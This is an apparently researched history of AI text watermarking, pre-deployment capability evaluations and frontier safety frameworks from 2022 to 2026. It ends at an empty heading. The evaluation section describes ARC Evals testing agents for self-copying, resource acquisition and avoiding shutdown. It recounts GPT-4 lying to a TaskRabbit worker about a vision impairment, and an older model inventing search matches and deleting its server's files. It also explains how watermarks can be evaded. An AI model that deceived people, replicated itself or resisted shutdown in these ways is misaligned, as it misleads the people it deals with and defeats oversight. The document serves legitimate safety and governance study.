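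SynthID-Text's links to earlier work are documented. The DeepMind team credited its seeding method to that work and compared its watermark with the Gumbel rule and the green list. Like Aaronson's version, SynthID-Text seeds from the previous four tokens, which make a sequence of five with the new one. Only the tournament was new, and in the team's tests it made watermarks easier to detect than either of the other methods.

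### Watermarks before language models

In 2001 Mikhail Atallah and colleagues described a program that hides a watermark in text by changing the grammatical structure of sentences while keeping their meaning. They wanted much the same things as later designers: a secret key, very few false positives, resistance to editing, and a detector that works without the original text. The chance of a false positive with a w-bit watermark is 2^(−w), or about one in a million for 20 bits. Others hid watermarks in the choice between synonyms. These programs had to rewrite existing text, which often made it worse.

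In 2011, Ashish Venugopal and colleagues, most of them at Google, avoided the rewriting by making a machine translation system favour outputs with certain hidden features that a statistical test could recognise later. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this "pioneering work", and it contains the central idea of the green list, which is to bias the choice during writing and count the results afterwards.

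Aaronson was therefore the first to propose a specific rule, and there is good reason to think he influenced the Stanford and DeepMind teams. The evidence that he was necessary is weak. By 2017 researchers had published both the biased choice and the random division of the vocabulary, and by early 2023 many people wanted a way to recognise machine-written text. Somebody would very probably have built a green list that year even if Aaronson had stayed in quantum computing.

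### Was it ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Aaronson had posted the transcript of his lecture two days earlier and given the lecture about two weeks before that, by which time the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had already built a working prototype, so ChatGPT can't have prompted his work. He expected students to hand in essays written by language models, and joked to AXRP that he had managed to see about three months into the future. Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis also saw the need before ChatGPT's release, and published a paper in September 2022 on the ethical need for watermarks in machine-generated language.

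The academic papers that followed look more like responses to ChatGPT. The Maryland paper mentions ChatGPT in its first sentence and includes an attack demonstrated on it on 15 December. The paper by Christ's team begins with a student who has a model do her homework, and the Stanford paper begins with a ban on ChatGPT answers at Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Authors often write their introductions last and mention whatever is in the news, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, three university groups published within about six months, after years of little interest in the subject. ChatGPT probably determined when they worked on watermarks but had little effect on how the watermarks work.

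### Governments and labels

China's internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for machine-made media, in January 2022, before both Aaronson's lecture and the release of ChatGPT. The rules came from concern about faked video and voices, and the final version took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers had to add marks to the content they generated, and visible labels where it might mislead the public, including on text from chatbots that imitate people. More detailed measures followed on 1 September 2025, requiring a visible label on machine-made text and a hidden label in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content). Metadata is easy to read but is lost when somebody copies the text into another document, whereas a statistical watermark stays in the text. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

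In the United States, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. One was to develop watermarks or other ways of showing where content came from, but it covered only audio and images, not text, for which researchers had just published three new designs. Slides for a talk by Christ and colleagues nevertheless list "Pressure from the US government" among the reasons to care about detecting machine-written text. The commitments came too late to have caused any of the 2022 and 2023 designs, though they may have helped researchers find an audience.

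The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes but did not require developers to mark their models' output. Negotiators added that duty after ChatGPT appeared. Under Article 50(2) of the final law, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market. China and the EU both ended up with visible labels for people and hidden ones for machines. The two kinds of label meet different needs, so two governments could easily have arrived at the combination separately.

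### Deployment in 2026

Google was using SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot by 2024, before any law required it. The company had compared nearly 20 million live responses, with and without watermarks, and found that watermarking did not worsen users' feedback. Its main rivals waited for the EU's requirement to mark machine-written text. Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic signed a voluntary code on that requirement and began to mark Claude's output worldwide. OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes a report that textGrain would at first cover only users in the EU, and that Anthropic had based its watermark on SynthID.

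Text watermarking is a clear case of common pressure. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents its watermark as a response to the AI Act, and Anthropic gave the same reason. The law explains the timing, but Anthropic's algorithm came from a competitor.

OpenAI had a working prototype in 2022 but did not put a text watermark into ChatGPT for almost four years. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had surveyed ChatGPT's users, and that nearly a third said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Aaronson had anticipated this problem when he took questions after his lecture. He hoped watermarks would become an industry standard that any responsible company would adopt, but he doubted that such standards would last without regulation once companies competed without restraint.

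The watermarks now in use are much weaker than the early experiments suggested. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The Stanford team had done far better at the same false-positive rate with shorter and more heavily edited passages, but its best results came from models that only continue a text. With Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, it could detect only about a quarter of the responses even before editing. The next word tends to be more predictable in larger models and in models trained to answer questions, which leaves less room for a watermark. Claude's watermark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains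 How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*.

Some Claude users complained that watermarks make its writing worse, but experts reject that claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). False accusations are a more serious worry, because the marks can also appear on human writing that Claude has edited, as *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) notes. A student who asks Claude to correct the grammar in her own essay may get back a watermarked version, and the detector can't show who had the ideas.

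People can also avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model themselves. The designs described here change the software that selects the tokens, not the model itself, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without that software. Aaronson told AXRP in 2023 that he did not know how to build a watermark into a model's weights so that nobody could remove it without retraining the model from scratch.

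## Capability evaluations before deployment, 2022 to 2026

A developer needs to know whether a model has dangerous abilities before releasing it. In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers might check whether the model can write a working cyberattack or guide a beginner through making a weapon. They try as hard as they can to get the model to succeed, because an attacker would too.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues bad aims of its own. Extreme harm here meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

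A worrying result should change what the developer does next. During training, the developer can pause to study the problem, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, it can hold the model back, add protections or release it in stages. A reassuring result lets the release go ahead, so a test that misses an ability can do harm by creating false confidence. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could make it much more capable, so earlier tests would have underestimated what GPT-3 could do.

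Histories of pre-deployment capability evaluations usually begin with ARC Evals, a small team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023.

### What ARC tested

ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano co-founded after running OpenAI's language model alignment team. It later became a separate organisation, METR. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, explained the project in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), a talk she gave shortly before GPT-4's release. The team wanted to know whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid shutdown. Barnes chose this ability because many plausible routes to catastrophe involve it, and because a model would probably acquire it before it could do anything as difficult as redesigning itself.

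A language model only produces text, so the testers wrote a short program that let it act. The model could run code on a server, hand a task to a new copy of itself, or write out its reasoning. The testers then gave it tasks that a self-copying program would have to manage, such as sending a phishing message to a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. If a step would have been a crime, a person made up a plausible response instead of letting it happen. When the model made a mistake, the testers sometimes corrected the mistake to see whether the model could then finish the task or would fail again later.

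Barnes showed her audience failures by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When testers asked it to improve the program that controlled it, the model sensibly delegated the search for the relevant lines in a file to a copy of itself. The copy found nothing, then summarized matches that did not exist. The model also tended to delete all the files on its own server.

ARC announced its results for the newer models, GPT-4 and Claude, in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, dated 17 March 2023. Neither model could do the whole task, but ARC's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* reports that they could do several parts of it.

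It is hard to know how reassuring a model's failure at a long task is, because a moderate improvement in the model can make a large difference to the danger. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the job 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. In ARC's fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that four agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. They did not think this gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless somebody tested those models partway through training.

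In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and messaged a TaskRabbit worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The story got more attention than ARC expected. However, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that people had been helping the agent when it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because the team wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models.

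ARC's testing was more a trial run than a working safeguard. ARC never had access to the version of GPT-4 that the public got, and it could not fine-tune (train further) the versions it did have, although Barnes considered fine-tuning part of the method. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card* that the released version had improved on some of the earlier versions' limitations, and that a reliable judgement would need more experiments. Neither company had published a rule about which result would stop a release.

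### Other tests before and during 2023

OpenAI had measured a model's abilities to judge its dangers well before ARC did. In July 2021 its researchers published a hazard analysis of Codex, a model that writes computer code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, partly to encourage others to do the same. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the full method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They took it from safety-critical engineering, where analysts list what could go wrong with a system and rate each hazard by its probability and severity. Since nobody understood very well how a language model might fail, they began by measuring what Codex could do. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it never correctly wrote programs whose parts had to run at the same time without interfering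 with each other.

Anthropic's first large tests measured whether a model would produce harmful text, which is closer to an alignment evaluation than to a capability evaluation. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 paid crowdworkers to make chatbots behave badly. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds did not. An ordinary crowdworker could hardly have judged a recipe for a virus. Ganguli and colleagues cited OpenAI's use of experts to attack its image generator DALL-E 2.

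When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI again began recruiting experts to test it, and eventually engaged more than 50. ARC's tests were part of this effort. The experts found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of research into nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, compared with using a search engine. However, many of its answers were vague or wrong, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. One tester connected it to chemistry tools and had it find compounds for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug.

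Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published in July 2023, describes how Anthropic also used experts, spending more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists over the previous six months. The specialists got sophisticated and accurate answers from the model, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic thought models might pose a real danger within two or three years. In this case testing had a modest effect on deployment, as Anthropic changed its training and added filters to its public model.

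Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with games such as Make-me-say, in which a model had to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. The MIT class in which students asked chatbots how one might cause a pandemic was, in effect, also a small capability evaluation.

Barnes told her audience that "a bunch of people" were also evaluating models for dangerous things, mostly with quick automated tests, whereas her team spent months probing a model by hand. ARC was probably the first outside group to test leading models for the ability to survive on their own. But OpenAI was already recruiting weapons and hacking experts in 2022, so it is hard to defend the claim that capability evaluations would not have happened without ARC. The tests also differed so much in subject and method that hardly any of the testers can have copied another's design, though this doesn't show whether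 they got the general idea from each other.

### Twenty-one authors and 51 experts

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, had 21 authors. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one each at Anthropic and ARC, two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford, and five at various universities and policy institutes. This range of affiliations does not necessarily mean that much of the field had reached the same conclusion by then.

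Many of them had worked together before. Christiano of ARC and Jack Clark of Anthropic had both come from OpenAI. Allan Dafoe of DeepMind had founded GovAI, where Jade Leung of OpenAI had worked. The acknowledgements mention two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's subject and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations that Leung helped to organise. They also list Barnes and OpenAI's Miles Brundage, who had worked on the Codex hazard analysis.

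The 21 signatures therefore can't count as 21 discoveries, or even as one for each employer. Shevlane and colleagues described work that several organisations had already begun and proposed a way to organise it, without claiming that the signatories had made separate discoveries. Their paper was an obvious shared source for anyone who started testing later.

GovAI's survey from the same spring raises a similar problem. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and nobody disagreed.

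Respondents supported almost every practice on the list. The average practice had 85% support, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had helped. It is easier to support testing in general than a rule about what to do after a bad result. They also admitted that they had probably favoured experts they knew when choosing whom to survey.

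Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven co-wrote the paper and five others are thanked in its acknowledgements for comments or discussions. Two other co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, helped to write the survey. If the correlation between respondents' opinions was only 0.1, the formula for Galton's problem reduces the 51 respondents to the equivalent of 8.5 independent opinions, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces them to about three.

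People may instead have joined the network because they already thought that powerful models needed testing, in which case they agreed before they had contact. The survey can't show which came first, because respondents reported what they believed and not how they had come to believe it. Academics gave the 50 practices a lower average rating than company staff did (1.16 against 1.54, on a scale from −2 to 2). That would fit an idea spreading outward from the companies, but the staff may have known more about their own models. Schuett and colleagues took the item on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4, so the respondents were endorsing a practice that already existed. Their answers show how widely people accepted the practice but are little evidence of where it began.

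### China's assessment before launch

In China, testing before release grew out of internet regulation. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization".

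That phrase is an arbitrary detail that shows where the rule came from. It had appeared in Chinese rules for internet services in 2018, and again in the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022. Under the 2022 rules, providers had to file within ten working days of starting a service. As ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out, this suggests that officials intended a simple registry, not a licence. Filing later became a condition of launching a public chatbot.

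A draft from April 2023 would have required every provider of generative AI to complete an assessment before launch. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, Baidu and other companies objected, and the final version covered only services that can influence public opinion. That category probably still includes any popular chatbot.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A provider must assess its training data, the text its model generates, and the questions its model refuses to answer, and submit a report when it files. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, plus 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample from the main bank,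 refuse at least 95% of a sample of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those it should answer. Provincial and national officials then review the filing, which takes three to six months, according to another Tech Jacks Solutions guide.

Some of the 31 risks, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, would be familiar in any country. CSET notes that others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the process as focused on content control.

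| | China's assessment | ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unlawful or harmful content in training data and answers | Ability to spread, gain resources and avoid shutdown |
| Meaning of a refusal | A success, if the question is forbidden | Nothing about what the model could do |
| Pass mark | Set in advance | None published |
| Who decides on release | The Cyberspace Administration of China | The company |
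| Legal force | Compulsory for services that can influence public opinion | Voluntary |

The second row matters most. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses every request to do so. It could pass the Chinese assessment but should be rated dangerous in a capability evaluation, because somebody may find a way around the refusals or steal the model. The Western work most similar to the Chinese test is by Ganguli and colleagues, who also examined what a chatbot would say.

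Whether China has the same safeguard therefore depends on how the safeguard is defined. If it is a test that a product must pass before launch, China had it in 2023, in a stricter form than the United States or Britain. If it is a search for dangerous abilities, China's assessment has little in common with it beyond the name. The assessment is very likely independent of ARC's work, since the April draft appeared less than a month after ARC announced its results and the draft's main ideas were years older.

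One passage in the Chinese document may have a foreign source. It tells providers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no test for them. The document's final version came out in February 2024, four months after China signed an international declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. By then these risks were a standard topic of international discussion, so the drafters could easily have learned of them there.

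### The pressures of 2023

The first tests began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so its release cannot explain them. OpenAI had been recruiting testers for GPT-4 since August, and Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* says selected researchers had access to Claude in 2022, before it went on sale. But ChatGPT did much to get governments involved. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* begins with ChatGPT's launch, the many Chinese chatbots that followed, and worldwide calls for stronger regulation.

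The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, the month after GPT-4 came out (Computer Weekly). When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department had one frontier AI specialist. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral party should develop tests of AI models, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

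This was the government's own reason for testing, but the people it recruited already had reasons of their own. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, who had both co-written the May paper, joined the taskforce's advisory board, and their co-author Divya Siddarth came on secondment. ARC Evals became a partner. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI, took charge of the work on hacking. The taskforce is good evidence that the idea had spread into government, but it does very little to show that the British state invented it separately.

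The voluntary commitments that seven American companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023 included watermarks and internal and external testing for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. They probably put outside pressure on those of the seven that had done little testing of this kind. Anthropic had started its biosecurity tests about six months earlier, and it said that it had been "pleased to advocate for" the commitments. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* also mentions its support for including red teaming. Since Anthropic was lobbying for a promise it was already keeping, it was hardly responding to pressure, though it may have been putting pressure on its rivals.

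Barnes had recommended much the same strategy in her talk. She wanted to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, have some friendly companies sign up, and then ask policymakers to make the standards mandatory. She thought officials would be glad to use work that others had already done. The resemblance between later government demands and ARC's earlier work was therefore partly planned.

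The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. The declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China. A smaller group of 11, without China, also agreed with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing new models. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* lists this agreement among the summit's results. Britain turned its taskforce into that institute, which had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024, according to its third progress report. The United States set up its own institute. Leung became chief technology officer of the British institute and Christiano head of AI safety at the American one, so two of the 21 authors were now helping to run government testing.

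### Outside testing in late 2026

Outside testing still depends on a few groups. METR says it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. In October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it has also investigated how the agents behaved in the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR can do this testing because the companies give it free access to their models, so it needs their cooperation.

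Demand for outside reviewers is about to grow. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, putting into practice voluntary commitments from September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor may do much less than ARC did, such as only checking that a company followed its own procedures. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

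Members of Congress have proposed laws on evaluation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which goes well beyond the early access to models that a June 2026 executive order requested. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. China has required similar approval for public chatbots since 2023, mainly because of what the chatbots might say.

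## Frontier safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

When ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public rule for acting on the results. Frontier safety frameworks later provided such rules.

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025. The frameworks have a well-documented shared source, although they could be mistaken for independent inventions. ARC Evals worked out the idea in 2023 and discussed it with a company and at least one government before any framework was public. The first three companies to publish a framework all cited ARC Evals' work.

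### How a framework works

The company first chooses a capability threshold, a level of ability that would be dangerous. It tests its models for that ability during training and before release, and specifies the protections a model at that level needs. If a model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready, the company halts until they are.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) organized its thresholds into ascending AI Safety Levels and put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks involved in surviving and copying itself. A model that fell just short would still count as level 3 if further training or better tools could get it there for less than 1% of the original training cost.

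A level 3 model needed security that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat, and Anthropic promised to pause training if that security wasn't ready. It also promised not to release such a model until experts had tried hard to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has the same parts in a different arrangement. OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding protections, in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if every grade after protections was medium or lower, and could go on developing it only if every grade was high or lower. For example, a model that could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course to make a known biological weapon was a high risk. OpenAI could keep working on that model,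 but could release it only if the protections brought the risk down to medium.

### Who had the idea?

Several parties claim some of the credit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) states that METR, formerly ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, says he worked with METR that year to develop and pitch it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, calls Anthropic the first company to publish a framework, and *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls Anthropic's policy "the original example". Anthropic (2026) writes that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards".

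Most of these claims are compatible, because METR and Karnofsky are talking about the concept, while GovAI is talking about the first company to publish. The best evidence for METR's claim is Anthropic's announcement of September 2023, in which Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. A company publishing a new policy has little reason to credit someone else for it. By February 2026, Anthropic was assessing its policy's achievements without mentioning METR.

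METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which outlined the idea, attributes much of the content and design to Paul Christiano and acknowledges help from Karnofsky and Chris Painter with framing and language.

The publication dates suggest the reverse of the real relationship between the two organisations. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its outline a week later. The phrase "responsible scaling" had already appeared in politics. On 13 September, California state senator Scott Wiener unveiled SB 294, a bill to make AI laboratories practise responsible scaling. Laboratories would have to say which dangers they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the senator's office reported that it had consulted the Alignment Research Center,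 and quoted Christiano in support. By 19 September, Christiano was also advising the British government's AI taskforce, according to the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

Christiano, too, drew on earlier work, including the May 2023 paper on extreme risks that he had co-written. Anthropic loosely modeled its safety levels on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

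The closest thing to an independent version of a responsible scaling policy is a board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. The board's first case was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) pointed out that the board had some features of such a policy. People were already discussing these policies by then, so OpenAI may have stressed the resemblance. The board had no say over training, and the companies did not publish its rules. In May 2024 a critic complained in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that Microsoft had still not explained the thresholds. Even so, two large companies apparently had a rule linking capability to release some months before anybody published one.

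### From one policy to twelve

| Date | Event | Known link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | Senator Wiener unveils SB 294 | His office consulted Christiano's organisation |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Credits ARC Evals, and government proposals in the UK, EU and US |
| September 2023 | British government asks leading companies for their safety policies | Christiano advises its taskforce |
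| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its outline | Mentions Wiener, the British technology secretary and Anthropic |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI says it is developing a framework | Replying to the British government |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Links to ARC Evals' outline |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI |
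| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul AI summit | Three of them already have one |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve published frameworks | |

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That fits OpenAI, which took 90 days, but is a loose description of DeepMind's 241 days, or almost eight months. The Seoul summit explains DeepMind's timing better than Anthropic's example does, because DeepMind released its framework just before the summit and planned to discuss it there, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

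In September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked AI companies for their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling" and including model testing, security and watermarks. DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the request as covering seven. The government and DeepMind both date the request only to September, so it may have come before or after Anthropic's policy.

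Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October, according to *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea and wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies. On 27 October the government published replies from seven companies, along with its own guidance. The guidance described capability scaling as setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific protections at each one. The accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, called this something "several are already putting into action". Only Anthropic had published a framework, though the government may also have been thinking of the board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

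OpenAI had to answer the government on capability scaling, and it replied that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It said it had avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger. In a public announcement the same month, OpenAI called the planned document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI was clearly using ARC Evals' ideas, since its list of dangers included "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges.

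OpenAI's finished framework, published in December, recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies. That text links to ARC Evals' outline, not to Anthropic's policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* also found the framework structurally similar to the outline. OpenAI must have known about Anthropic's policy too, but it had a commercial reason to cite a nonprofit instead of a rival, so the link doesn't show whether the outline or the policy influenced it more.

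Google DeepMind seems to have got the idea at least partly through the British government. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) described its framework as following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British name for the idea. The first footnote of the *Frontier Safety Framework* cites the British guidance, then METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The British guidance still came first in the third version, from September 2025.

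However, much of the British pressure can't be counted as a separate cause, because Christiano was advising the taskforce while the government was making its request. ARC Evals also mentions a speech by Donelan in its outline, among recent discussions of responsible scaling. The common pressure and the shared source therefore overlapped, and companies that never read the outline could have learned its main idea from a minister's letter.

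At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. OpenAI welcomed the promise as "aligning with steps we have already taken". For the others it was a new obligation, due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published their frameworks at about that time. Nine of the twelve frameworks on METR's December 2025 list came after Seoul, so they are weak evidence of how much Anthropic's example alone influenced other companies. The promise also had limited effect, since eight of the twenty signatories were still missing from the list.

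### What the twelve have in common

For its 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Protections for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
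| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The elements that all twelve policies share are poor evidence of copying, because almost any safety policy would include them. Capability thresholds are more distinctive, but the policies from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA don't have them. Cohere's mostly covers ordinary harms such as malware and discrimination. These three companies may have kept their promise by publishing the kind of policy they would have written anyway.

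The way the elements cluster is more informative. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine. If each element appeared as often as METR found but independently of the others, the chance that a policy had all nine would be

(9/12) × (11/12) × (9/12) × (8/12) × (7/12) × (9/12) ≈ 0.15,

leaving out the three elements that every policy has. We would then expect about two complete policies, not six. Companies apparently tended to adopt the elements as a package, which is what we would expect if they worked from a common outline. It could also be that companies that take the exercise seriously include more of everything. METR's choice of elements adds to the apparent similarity as well, because it first drew up the comparison in 2024 from three early policies and looked for what they had in common.

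The wording is better evidence of who copied whom. OpenAI's 2023 framework and Microsoft's later one both grade the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as low, medium, high or critical, and define these grades in nearly the same way. At medium, the model helps an existing expert to create a known threat. At high, it helps an expert to create a novel threat or a less skilled person to create a known one. At critical, it helps an expert to create a "highly dangerous novel threat", or enables people with little or no skill to create a known one. Two companies might both choose four grades by chance, but they are very unlikely to define them so similarly by chance. OpenAI and Microsoft were close partners with a joint review board, so copying would have been easy.

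Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" also resembles DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but the wording is ordinary, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, used ARC Evals' term for autonomous replication.

The most distinctive feature of Anthropic's framework, a scale modelled on biosafety levels, did not spread to the other leading companies. DeepMind wrote separate critical levels for each kind of danger, and Meta began from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" them. This doesn't rule out copying, since companies may have avoided Anthropic's labels so as not to advertise a rival's policy. But the frameworks' wording supports Williams and Freund's statement that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's less than one might expect.

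Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition used the same dollar figure, as did the earlier May 2023 paper on extreme risks, which had authors from both companies. Nothing about AI makes that figure a natural threshold, so the two companies most likely took it from that paper or from the discussions around it.

All twelve frameworks are public commitments, so outsiders can hold companies to them even if the companies didn't arrive at them independently.

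### How much credit should Anthropic get?

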